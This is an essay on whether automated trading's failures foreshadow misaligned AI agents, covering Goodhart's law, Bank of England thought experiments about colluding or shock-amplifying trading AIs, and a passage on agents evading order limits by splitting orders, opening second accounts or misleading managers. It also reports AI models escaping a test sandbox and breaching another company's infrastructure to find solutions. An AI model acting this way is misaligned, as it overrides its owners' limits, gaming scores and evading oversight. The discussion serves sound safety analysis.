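# What the track record of automated trading shows about agents that pursue proxies

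## How automated trading works and what its systems are told to aim at

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets through software that decides on or places orders without a person approving each one. The makers of this software, called a trading system, build, tune or select it to raise or hit a target, which is a measurable quantity such as the day's profit or the average price paid for a block of shares. The target is nearly always a proxy, a stand-in for something that people want but find harder to measure. This interests people who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because much of their worry concerns misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its owner or the public wants from it. Traders have used programs with narrow numerical targets for decades, with real money and against rivals.

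Software now does most of the trading in several large markets. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 reported that algorithms accounted for about 70 percent of trading in US shares and more than half of trading in US futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today). According to a 2025 editorial in the newspaper *Business Standard*, algorithms had reached roughly 54 percent of ordinary share trading by value on India's National Stock Exchange, where most traders of ordinary shares are individuals.

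Official definitions can be looser than the one above. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, counts a trade as algorithmic whenever software sets its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader must approve it before it goes out. Figures for "algorithmic" trading may therefore include a good deal of trading that a person approved.

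### Orders, liquidity and leverage

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, an electronic list of unaccepted offers to buy and sell an asset. A limit order specifies a price and waits in the list, while a market order trades immediately at the best price available. The bid is the highest buy price in the list, the ask is the lowest sell price, and the spread is the difference between them. Orders with better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the oldest usually trades first. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains that a limit order may get a better price than a market order would, but may never trade.

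A trading system's orders change the prices that it reads. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example in Microsoft shares. The bid is $24.062 and the ask is $24.069. Someone sends an order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The order book has 1,000 shares for sale at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08, so the buyer gets 1,700 shares, each at the price its seller had posted. The other 300 stay in the book as the new bid, at $24.08, and the ask is now $24.09. That one order has raised the midpoint between bid and ask by about two cents.

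Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much. Waiting limit orders supply it, and market orders and cancellations remove it. Japanese data give an idea of how quickly it can come and go. The Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) reports that Japan had 55 registered high-speed traders at the end of June 2025. They did about a third of the trading in Tokyo-listed shares by value, but sent around 75 percent of new orders and around 85 percent of cancellations.

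Leverage is the size of a trader's positions divided by the trader's own capital. When it is high, a modest flaw in a strategy can ruin the trader. A fund with $10 million of its own and $100 million of positions has a leverage of ten, so a 1 percent fall in those positions costs it a tenth of its capital and a 10 percent fall wipes out all of it. Lenders usually demand more collateral well before that point, and the fund then has to sell to whatever buyers are left.

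### Kinds of trading system and their targets

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) defines a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". These objectives differ widely between kinds of system.

An execution algorithm splits one large order into many small ones and times them to avoid the kind of price move in the Microsoft example. Somebody else, perhaps a pension fund, has already decided what to buy or sell. The algorithm's target is a benchmark price. The research firm Greenwich (2021) found that the most popular type in the US share market in 2020, with 20 percent of algorithmic volume, aimed to minimise implementation shortfall, which is the difference between the price when the investor decided to trade and the average price the investor got. Another common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which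 is the total amount paid for shares in the period divided by the number of shares traded.

Market makers post limit orders to both buy and sell, and earn the spread between the two prices. At the Microsoft prices above, buying 1,000 shares at the bid and selling them at the ask earns $7, so market makers want to trade many shares. The shares they hold between buying and selling may lose value. The usual target is therefore income from the spread minus losses on the shares held, often with a cap on how many can be held.

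The term "high-frequency trading" describes how fast a system trades more than what it aims at. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term has no precise legal definition. Japan's Financial Services Agency attributes about 15 percent of the value of high-speed trading in Tokyo shares to market making, another 15 percent to arbitrage (buying something in one place and selling the same or a nearly identical thing elsewhere for more), and about 45 percent to directional bets on which way the price will go next. The rest falls under other strategies. The target for most of this activity is short-term trading profit.

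Systematic funds also follow rules, but they typically hold positions for days or months. A common target is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Researchers at such a fund use a backtest to simulate how candidate rules would have done on past data, and keep the ones that score well. The program that trades may be quite simple, as most of the searching happened earlier, when the firm chose among strategies. In that sense the firm itself is an optimiser, a process that searches for whatever scores best on a target.

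A learning algorithm does more of the search for a trading rule itself. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and shifts toward those that brought a higher numerical reward. The reward is the target, and nobody writes the resulting trading rule by hand. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) applies this method to the execution problem. The IMF found that by 2024 financial firms had used machine learning for about twenty years, but mostly to produce signals for an existing system or a human trader. Most of the market participants it consulted were uneasy about letting AI trade without human oversight.

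The newest kind of trading system is the general-purpose agent, a language model that uses tools to do many kinds of tasks. Its target may be just a one-sentence instruction to make money.

### Three places where a proxy can fail

A fund that adopts a strategy because it did well in a backtest is using a test score as a proxy for future profit, and profit as a proxy for what its owner wants. Anyone who calls the strategy good for the economy is also using the owner's profit as a proxy for the market's purpose.

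A strategy's test score fails as a proxy for profit when the strategy loses money in live trading. A common cause is overfitting, which means choosing a strategy that fits chance patterns in past data and so fails on new data. The owner bears the loss, so they have a strong reason to investigate it.

Owners of trading systems want profit, but they also want to stay solvent, stay out of court and keep their clients. A system can do well on profit by breaking the rules against market manipulation, or by taking on a small chance of ruin in exchange for steady earnings until the ruin happens. The owner may learn of the problem late, from a lender or a regulator.

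The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *A Path Forward for the U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2022) gives a standard view of the stock market's purpose, which is to help capital go where it is productive by establishing accurate prices. Investors also need liquidity so that they can buy and sell easily. Trading for private profit often serves these ends. A market maker earns the spread by supplying liquidity, and arbitrage brings prices for the same asset closer together. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

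Sometimes private profit and public purpose diverge completely. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) cites the energy company Enron as an example. Some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation formula, and an owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance so that the formula yields prices in its favour. The owner profits, so no loss prompts it to change course. This makes the gap the hardest of the three for markets to correct by themselves. A firm that trades on a bad backtest loses money fairly reliably, but a firm that profits at other people's expense loses money only if somebody outside the firm imposes the loss.

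### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This problem is generally known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four ways this happens.

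The regressional variant needs nothing more than noise. Write the proxy as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is random error. Picking a high M means picking, in part, a high X. If G and X are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, the expected goal for a given score m is

E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, half of any score is luck on average. In trading, the best of several hundred backtests is partly a good strategy and partly a lucky one, and will probably earn less than its score.

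Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the formula can discount the score in advance. The two views are compatible because discounting corrects the forecast without removing the luck from the score.

The harm from this luck depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the error follows a normal curve. If the error instead follows a power law, under which huge values are far more common, and has a thicker tail than the goal, then a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers. The second case is worth taking seriously in trading because financial returns are known to produce extreme values more often than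 a normal curve would.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing a high score leads to conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For instance, a fund that seeks the highest Sharpe ratio may end up selling insurance against market crashes, which earns steady returns until a crash. The relationship may fail because the model was always too simple, or because the world behaves differently past some threshold. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

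In the causal variant, the optimiser's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind. This can happen even if the builder understood the wind correctly beforehand. Similarly, an execution algorithm with VWAP as its benchmark may do so much of the day's trading that its own trades help set the average. If it did all of the trading, it would match VWAP exactly, however far it had moved the price.

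In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* notes that the price is more likely to rise when more shares are waiting on the buy side of the book than on the sell side, and a program can trade on that signal. A rival can exploit the program by spoofing, which is generally illegal. The rival posts large buy orders that it means to cancel, waits for the program to bid the price up, and sells to it.

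Several variants often occur together. The last two are especially likely in markets, because large orders move prices and traders profit from their rivals' mistakes.

### Trading as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is a situation that researchers did not arrange but can study somewhat as if they had, because events outside their control exposed some people or systems to a condition and not others. Automated trading fits the term only loosely, since it seldom offers a clean comparison group, but it has other unusual strengths as evidence. The targets are numbers that somebody wrote down. Rivals search for weaknesses more persistently than most testers could, and the losses are real, so firms had strong reasons to prevent them. After the worst failures, officials with the power to demand records have reconstructed events in detail. Researchers also did not stage these failures, whereas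 people can always suspect of a laboratory demonstration of a misbehaving AI that its designers set it up to produce the misbehaviour.

The record is biased toward failures, because inquiries follow disasters and a system that trades for ten years without incident leaves no public file. Firms also keep their code secret. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how trading systems fail than of how often they fail.

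People disagree about whether the failures in automated trading's track record came from systems competently pursuing targets that left out something important, or from malfunctions. The disputed cases include the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour by software at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, and the plunge and rebound of US share prices within minutes in May 2010. If the targets were at fault, a more capable system could do more damage with the same instructions. Better engineering should reduce malfunctions, however, so if they were the cause, we may learn little from these cases about an agent that works as designed.

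## The case that trading failures forewarn of misaligned agents

People who see the trading record as a warning mostly blame the targets that trading systems pursue rather than malfunctions. Some come from AI safety and others from central banking, and the two groups have somewhat different worries.

### Bostrom's reading of the flash crash

The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts the crash of May 2010 in *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Trading programs with simple rules set off one another's selling, until an automatic halt interrupted the fall. Grossi (2016), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, draws several lessons from the episode. Simple and predictable programs can have chaotic effects when they interact. They can also do harm without malice, as these programs were built only to make a little money at a time, very quickly. An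 instruction that is sensible 99.9 percent of the time can be catastrophic when an assumption behind it fails. A program usually "just does what it does", in Bostrom's words, whereas a person who saw absurd results could stop and ask what had gone wrong.

The programs of 2010 were fast but, as Grossi notes, not especially intelligent. The crash is therefore some evidence that narrow instructions are dangerous without common sense, but no evidence that more intelligence makes the danger worse. To show that it does, we need an account of what a more capable trading system would learn to do.

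### Hall's two kinds of failure

Jonathan Hall's speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) gives the most detailed account. Hall is a former trader who sits on the Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that watches for threats to the financial system. The speech is a thought experiment about what would happen if deep neural networks chose and carried out trades themselves. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of connections, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections. The more layers a network has, the harder it is to understand or predict.

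Hall distinguishes two ways such a network can go wrong. In model failure, the network doesn't do what its makers asked. In model misspecification, it does, but the request turns out to have been a mistake.

Hall illustrates model failure with a picture of a panda. In 2014, researchers changed its pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then identified the animal as a gibbon with very high confidence. A tiny change in market prices might likewise flip a network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", either by chance or because a rival arranged it. The people watching would struggle to tell whether the network had made an error or found a real pattern in the prices that they couldn't see.

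Hall explains misspecification with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system that ends up devoting the universe to making paperclips because its owner asked for as many as possible. The story illustrates that great intelligence can serve a very narrow goal. Hall applies this idea and Goodhart's law to finance, where each trader tries to maximise returns while the public wants a stable and efficient market.

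Only misspecification directly supports the idea that trading failures forewarn of misaligned agents, since better training should cure the confusion of pandas with gibbons.

### Val, which trades on value

Hall then imagines two trading systems. "Val" estimates what an asset is really worth, buys when the price is lower and sells when it is higher. It learns from past prices and all the economic data it can read, and it works within limits on risk and losses. People may train it further by comparing pairs of its outputs and choosing the one they prefer. Hall points out that this avoids the difficulty of writing down a good target, but it means nobody knows what the firm's target is.

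At first, Val does well because it reacts to news faster than people can. Investors move their money to it, and human traders leave the market. Hall saw the same thing happen in trading on economic announcements. Early in Hall's career, people raced one another to trade on the US jobs figures, but no sensible person now expects to profit that way.

This makes prices more accurate, but Hall expects it to make the market more brittle too. Val may be as fragile as the network that mislabeled an image as a gibbon. As more money follows one strategy, funds need more leverage to keep their returns up, so a modest change in conditions hurts them more. And once firms agree on the best kind of model, none has a financial reason to pay for a different one, so many systems would make the same trades and the same mistakes.

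Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. In the mid-1990s its success led funds and banks to hire mathematicians as traders, and probably explains why they hired Hall, a physicist with no experience of finance. Many of them believed that the market was offering free money to anyone clever enough, and that a trader should double a position that went wrong. The Asian crisis of 1997 and the Russian crisis of 1998 caused LTCM to collapse almost completely after four years, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The fund's risk calculations had left out data from earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987.

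LTCM is good evidence that a clever and highly leveraged strategy can earn steady returns for years and then fail suddenly. But people ran LTCM, so it isn't evidence about whether neural networks would be worse. Hall has an intuition that they would make trading more correlated, but allows that Val and similar systems might form a market as diverse as the present one. The difference between people and neural networks matters less if we think of the firm itself as an optimiser. LTCM searched for high returns and found some that depended on calm markets.

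### Flo, which trades on other traders

"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Suppose an asset is already priced below its fair value, but its holders will soon have to sell more of it. Val would buy, but Flo would sell, pushing the price even further below fair value. Some high-frequency systems already do something like this over short periods, for instance by sending small orders and watching how others respond.

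Hall supposes that Flo learns by reinforcement learning in a market with other learning agents. Since they meet repeatedly, Flo may learn to cooperate with them at everyone else's expense, as learning programs have done in simulated markets. Flo can also profit from the sudden shifts in supply and demand that hurt Val. Hall asks why a system that benefits from these shifts wouldn't act to make them larger or more likely. At the extreme, Flo might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and so amplify any shock, a tendency that could stay hidden on normal days.

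Flo is more worrying than Val because its owner would profit from a worse crash while the public bore the cost, much as Enron profited from electricity pricing rules at the public's expense.

The evidence for Flo is thinner, however. Simulations support the step about cooperation, but Hall gives no example of a trading program that learned to amplify shocks in a real market. Human traders already have the same incentive, and regulators use rules against market abuse to restrain them. Hall is cautiously optimistic that firms could train Flo to respect such rules, but says they would need to check that it valued compliance itself and wasn't just avoiding detection.

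### From thought experiment to official warnings

Hall said in 2024 that these risks came from possible future systems, not from anything then visible in the market. A survey by the Dutch markets regulator had found that firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical models rather than neural networks. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that AI did not yet threaten the stability of the financial system (Gerace, 2025, *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring*). The possible risks Hall mentioned included herding and closer links between important sectors (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

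By 2026, officials were saying more about autonomous agents. In *Agents of change* (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, discussed how these agents were changing markets and payments. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. In November, Hall warned of essentially the same dangers as the 2024 speech, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

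The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, went further by citing recent incidents, which it said had "further illustrated the challenges in aligning and controlling" both single agents and groups of them. But its summary connects these incidents mainly with cyber and operational risks, not with trading losses. The Bank's committee also considered markets where many agents react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

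*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders consider agentic traders "a long way off", partly because an agent might go rogue.

### Brunnermeier on agents that nobody can read

Part of the worry about Flo is that nobody would notice what it had learned. Markus Brunnermeier (2026) makes a more general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers and economists. Economists usually assume that people may know different facts but can describe the world to one another in shared terms. That assumption may not hold for AI agents. They learn from human writing and can predict how people will respond, while people may be unable to translate an agent's decision rule into concepts they have. Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding.

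The paper defines understanding relative to a question. Let M be somebody's picture of the world, and let a(M, i) be the answer that it gives when some change i occurs, such as a rise in interest rates. The person understands the matter if, for every correct and more detailed picture M′ and every relevant change i,

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference that doesn't matter. In other words, learning more true details wouldn't change the answer much. By this definition, a firm can discover that it misunderstood its trading agent, but it can never conclusively confirm that it understands it.

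An employer who suspects that an employee has different aims can audit the work and write penalties into a contract. These measures help because the employer can interpret what the audit finds. Brunnermeier argues that if nobody can interpret an agent's decision rule, misalignment becomes "undetectable rather than merely contractible".

In Brunnermeier's trading example, a firm trains a system to maximise risk-adjusted returns, using data from several decades of falling interest rates. Long-dated bonds gain value when rates fall, so the system may learn to pursue holding these bonds instead of returns. When rates start to rise, it goes on competently buying bonds that lose money. Researchers call this inner misalignment, a mismatch between the objective used in training and the one the system learned. In outer misalignment, the training objective itself is a poor proxy for what people want.

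"Undetectable" seems too strong for this example. The two objectives lead to the same trades on all the past data, so an ordinary backtest couldn't distinguish them. A simulation with rising rates might reveal the difference, and losses eventually would. The word fits Flo better, since no loss would expose it.

Brunnermeier treats the flash crash of 2010 and a sudden jump in US government bond prices in 2014 as warnings, because the speed of trading made both hard to understand. If traders can't tell why a price is falling, they are reluctant to buy, and their absence makes the fall worse. Systems that people can't understand could therefore destabilise a market even if none of them was misaligned.

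The paper also draws on evidence from outside finance. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw during a cybersecurity test, gained access to the internet, and broken into part of the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. The test had weakened some of the models' usual safeguards, but their internet access was supposed to be blocked. This is a fairly direct case of general-purpose agents pursuing a score in ways their makers didn't want. But Brunnermeier presents the paper as a speculative study of extreme scenarios and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

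### Trading as a place where dangerous agents might first appear

Besides providing warnings, trading may be one of the likelier places for somebody to build a dangerous agent. Better trading systems make money directly, so firms have a strong reason to use the most capable AI they can get. Firms also compete for many of the same profits, so a system that is good enough this year may not be good enough next year. The goal of making money also has no natural stopping point, since an owner can nearly always use more. A system that predicts prices over months would benefit from a detailed model of economies, politics and human psychology, and that kind of knowledge would also help it influence them.

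The most advanced systems may not go to trading first. The fastest kinds of trading leave too little time to run a large model, although a large model could design and adjust the fast program in the background. More importantly, a very capable agent could earn far more by building a company around a new product than by trading.

### The shared argument

Bostrom, Hall and Brunnermeier don't set out one common argument, but the strongest version of the view runs roughly as follows.

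1. The targets of trading systems leave out things that their owners or the public care about. (Empirical)
2. A system that searches hard enough for ways to raise its target will tend to find some that damage what the target leaves out. (Empirical, with support from the theory behind Goodhart's law)
3. This process, more than malfunction, explains important failures in the trading record. (Empirical)
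4. Owners, rivals and regulators often fail to notice or stop the damage in time. (Empirical)
5. General-purpose agents told to make money will be similar in these respects, and greater capability will widen their search for profit more than it improves their grasp of what people meant. (Partly empirical, as researchers can test present agents, and partly a judgement about future ones)

The conclusion is that the failures of trading systems are an early and mild sample of what misaligned agents will do.

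Premise 1 is hard to deny. If premise 3 is false, the historical record loses most of its value as a warning, though Val and Flo could still be accurate forecasts. Premise 5 looks the most open to doubt. Brunnermeier says that misalignment arises most naturally in systems that maximise an explicit objective, such as a program trained only on trading profit. A language-model agent is never guided by "make money" alone, because training, instructions, permissions and monitoring also shape how it behaves.

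The view also has consequences that we can check against the rest of the evidence:

| Question | What to expect if the view is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong at Knight Capital and in the 2010 flash crash? | The programs followed their instructions, which left out something important | Faults made the programs depart from what their makers intended them to do |
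| Does a good record on past data show real skill? | Searching through more strategies raises backtest scores much more than live profits | High backtest scores predict live profits well, even after a long search |
| Does competition correct trading systems? | Rivalry pushes firms into similar, leveraged positions that fail together | Losses remove bad strategies before they hurt anyone else |
| Do profit-seeking algorithms find forbidden or harmful methods unaided? | Some learn to collude or manipulate prices though nobody asked them to | They do so only when designers steer them towards it |
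| Can outside limits and stops contain a trading system? | Limits catch the dangers that people foresaw, and capable systems find others | Simple limits work even on systems that nobody understands |
| How do language-model agents behave when told to make money? | Some deceive people or break rules for profit, and more capable models do it more often or more skilfully | More capable models break fewer rules under the same instructions and pressure |

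## The case that they were ordinary faults, and the doubt that they carry over

People can object in two ways to the conclusion that trading failures are a warning about misaligned agents. They can say that the failures were ordinary ones of engineering and management, which better practice reduces. Or they can say that, whatever caused the failures, trading systems differ too much from general-purpose agents for us to learn much about the agents from them. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who thinks Knight Capital simply had a software bug may still fear AI agents for reasons unrelated to trading.

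### Faults that computers make faster and bigger

Kirilenko and Lo (2013) state the engineering view well in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*. Andrei Kirilenko had recently been chief economist at the US futures regulator, and Andrew Lo is a finance professor who also helps run an investment firm. They start from Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will, and add that with computers it will go wrong "faster and bigger". A chainsaw clears brush much faster than a handsaw and causes much worse accidents, but nobody blames those accidents on the chainsaw having the wrong target.

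The paper reviews five incidents, which have less in common than one might expect. Besides Knight and the flash crash, it covers heavy losses at hedge funds in August 2007, technical trouble with share launches at two exchanges in 2012, and a case of market manipulation. In the share launches, much of the trouble lay in the exchanges' own systems. In the manipulation case, a trader used software for spoofing, with one whole episode taking 839 milliseconds, and the software did what the trader wanted.

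Kirilenko and Lo put much of the blame on competition for speed. Risk checks slow orders down, so some firms leave the checks out, and the fastest firms with the fewest safeguards earn the most. They call this a "race to the bottom". This explains the faults as bad management, but it also resembles Goodhart's law at the level of the firm. A firm that pursues profit through speed gives up safety, and the lost safety doesn't show in its results until something breaks. So a bug in the code and a poor target for the firm can both contribute to the same loss.

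They don't think that fixing individual programs would be enough, because decisions that are best for each firm can combine to make the whole market fragile. They want regulators to:

- treat markets as engineered systems and borrow methods from transport, manufacturing and nuclear power
- put automatic safeguards at several levels, since people can't react quickly enough
- obtain the code and test data behind automated rules, and audit them continuously with programs of their own
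- avoid favouring any particular technology.

They are less supportive of banning high-frequency trading or taxing every transaction, both of which would reduce liquidity. None of their four principles involves choosing better targets for trading systems.

### When careful firms make a crash worse

But better practice may have limits. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) apply two rival theories of accidents to automated markets. One is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to this theory, serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads from one to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may add to the danger by making the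 system more complex.

Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work for years without disaster, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organisations look hard for small faults, distrust simple explanations and let the people who know most make decisions in an emergency. Most are public bodies without competitors, so a trading firm may not be able to copy them.

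Min and Borch found one that tried. Their project included 189 interviews at 141 institutions, and they spent time inside Tyler Capital, a London firm whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables it used to monitor the system in the US, though the network provider had laid them far apart to prevent this. The system was in the exchange's data centre and kept trading normally. Staff still had a slower way to monitor it, but the head of trading decided this wasn't good enough and used the kill switch, which stops all of a firm's orders at once. The following year, Tyler Capital simulated a catastrophe with help from a law firm, and its engineers had to loosen the system's controls to make the scenario possible.

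This is decent evidence that a firm can run a learning system cautiously. But Tyler Capital chose to let the researchers name it, and Min and Borch think it had probably gone further than most of its rivals. Its response to the cut cables also took almost 30 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million in only 45 minutes. Tyler Capital would probably have responded faster to a fault in the trading itself.

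More surprisingly, they found that good practice at each firm can make the market less stable. During the 2010 crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data ran more than 20 seconds late on average for several stocks, while its direct feed to trading firms was about 0.008 seconds late. Many firms' programs compared the two feeds as a safety check and stopped trading when the two didn't match. Each pause was prudent, but together they took buyers out of a falling market. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once losses reach a set level, can do similar damage, because each sale pushes the price towards the level that triggers the next one. The official report treated the data-related pauses as a minor factor in the crash, though later researchers think they mattered more.

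These pauses fit each account of the failures only in part. The programs worked as their owners intended, but what they did was not what the market needed or the public wanted. However, no optimiser had searched for a profitable way to harm the market, and there is no particular reason to think a cleverer program would have done more damage by pausing. Min and Borch recommend reliable practice within firms and measures for the whole market, such as less leverage or a stronger duty on market makers to keep trading.

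### The trading that nobody investigates

The famous failures are also a selected sample, a handful of disasters over several decades out of an enormous amount of trading. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) reports that by the end of 2005, the average large company's shares on the New York Stock Exchange drew about 250 electronic messages a minute, counting orders, cancellations and trade reports. The paper's sample had about 190 large companies, so their shares drew some 18 million messages in a trading day of six and a half hours.

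But how rare failures are depends on how large they must be to count. Min and Borch cite research that found about fourteen small flash crashes on an average US trading day. That would be roughly 3,500 a year, most of which go largely unnoticed.

A million orders on a calm day are also weak evidence about how a system will behave in the next crisis. They all come from the same conditions, so they shouldn't be counted as a million separate successful tests. And a system that profits at the public's expense may never cause an incident that anyone investigates. The large number of uneventful orders is therefore a strong reason to think that malfunctions are rare, but a much weaker reason to think that misalignment is rare.

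### What automation did to trading costs and prices

The evidence mostly suggests that automation made markets better. We would expect it to have made them worse if the pursuit of private profit usually damaged what the public wants from markets.

Trading costs were already falling as automation spread, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other. To address this, Hendershott and colleagues used a change at the New York Stock Exchange, where people called specialists had published the best prices by hand. In early 2003 the exchange switched to automatic updates, which helped algorithms, and it switched different stocks at different times. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that had switched with stocks that hadn't, within a larger sample of 943 stocks from 2001 to 2005.

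For large companies, the switch narrowed both the posted spread and the spread traders paid. Liquidity suppliers lost less to better-informed traders. The switch had no significant effect for smaller companies, perhaps because it influenced algorithmic trading in their shares less. To the researchers' surprise, liquidity suppliers also earned more, so they kept part of the gain. This may be because the best algorithms had few competitors at first.

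*Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* (2020) covers 42 stock markets from 2001 to 2011. It studies the extra algorithmic trading that came with the introduction of colocation, a service that lets traders put their computers next to the exchange's. On average, this trading improved liquidity, made prices reflect information better and lowered costs for large investors. It also made prices more volatile over short periods.

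*Rise of the Machines*, a study of currency markets by Chaboud, Vega and colleagues, linked algorithmic trading with fewer opportunities for arbitrage, a sign of more consistent prices. The study also found signs that the algorithms' strategies were highly correlated, but this didn't appear to make the market work worse. That is some evidence against Hall's worry about systems that all make the same trades, although similar strategies might cause harm mainly in a crisis.

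Some of the evidence is unfavourable. *Ultra-Fast Activity and Intraday Market Quality* (2018) finds that spreads are wider and fewer shares are on offer when very fast machine activity is higher. Kirilenko and Lo describe a study of a popular US futures contract, in which high-frequency traders made large, steady profits at little risk, and the most profitable took liquidity instead of supplying it. The case for the fastest kinds of automated trading is weaker than the case for the rest.

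The benefits count strongly against the view that optimising a proxy nearly always damages the goal. They count less strongly against the view that it brings good results on most days and severe harm occasionally, since an average over mostly ordinary days would look much the same whether or not that view is right. The benefits also arose because of competition. A market maker has to offer better prices than its rivals to get trades, which ties its profit to something investors want. An agent told to make money by any available means might not face a similar constraint.

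### Why trading systems may be a poor guide

People who blame the failures on bad targets may still doubt that those failures reveal much about general-purpose agents. A trading system can do little except place, change and cancel orders, and it usually gets quick feedback in the form of profits and losses. The systems in the historical record also had no representation of their owners or of what their owners meant by their instructions.

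In many trading systems, the sophisticated part only predicts prices, and much simpler code turns its predictions into orders. The predictor's makers score it on accuracy. It has no concept of money or of a limit on how much the firm may hold, so it has nothing to gain by evading the limit. If it works badly, engineers can change it. The whole firm, including its people, may be a better comparison with an agent that pursues profit.

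A general-purpose agent can write software, send messages and persuade people to do things. Trading profit is about as easy to measure as any goal, but the tasks people give such an agent may take much longer to judge. *What failure looks like*, an essay on the risks of AI, points out that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading somebody. Helping them work out what is true is harder to measure.

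Quick feedback lets owners correct a trading system that loses money, so agents with slower tasks might do more damage before anyone noticed. But quick feedback also gives an optimiser far more chances to find flaws in its target, and an agent that gets one result a year can't learn to exploit a measure in the same way.

It is also hard to see how a trading program could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A program could conceivably become superintelligent while its makers still believed that the worst it could do was lose their money, but that would require both an extraordinary system and extraordinarily mistaken makers. Even makers who understood the danger might not stop, because a firm with the most capable AI might expect at every stage to profit more from investing further than from stopping. This argument is persuasive about the firm's incentives, but it doesn't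 explain how the program would become so powerful in the first place.

It is also possible that owners would use a powerful AI only as an adviser rather than hand over control, because executives and investors suffer when a decision goes badly. The trading record does seem relevant here, and it is evidence against this possibility. Firms gave software direct control over enormous sums because it was profitable to do so. They also set limits on the software and had staff watch it. Human traders can make very expensive mistakes too, for instance by adding a few zeros to an order.

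### Knowing what the owner meant

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* quotes an analyst as saying after the Knight disaster that "Computers do what they're told." It also raises the concern that more general systems may learn to make money in dangerous ways their programmers never intended. Language models complicate both statements because they can often infer the intent behind their instructions.

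Some limits block any order above a certain size. A learning program rewarded for profit might learn to place two orders just below the limit instead. Learning this doesn't require any concept of a safety measure, or even of a limit. The staff can see the pattern in the program's orders and change the program.

A language-model agent could recognise that splitting the order defeats the purpose of the limit, and decline to do it. This would prevent many failures in which software follows instructions too literally. But an agent that put enough weight on making the trade could use the same understanding to evade the limit more effectively. It might open a second account, or give a manager a plausible reason to raise the limit, and neither would show up in the first account's orders. Similarly, an agent that understands why spoofing is illegal may avoid it, or may be able to make it look innocent.

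An agent can understand its owner's wishes without giving them weight. We can't use the older trading record to estimate how often an agent that understands those wishes will also comply with them, because the programs in it didn't understand them. More capable agents could be safer or more dangerous than trading systems, and we need experiments on the agents themselves to find out which.

### Whether AI traders would be more rational than people

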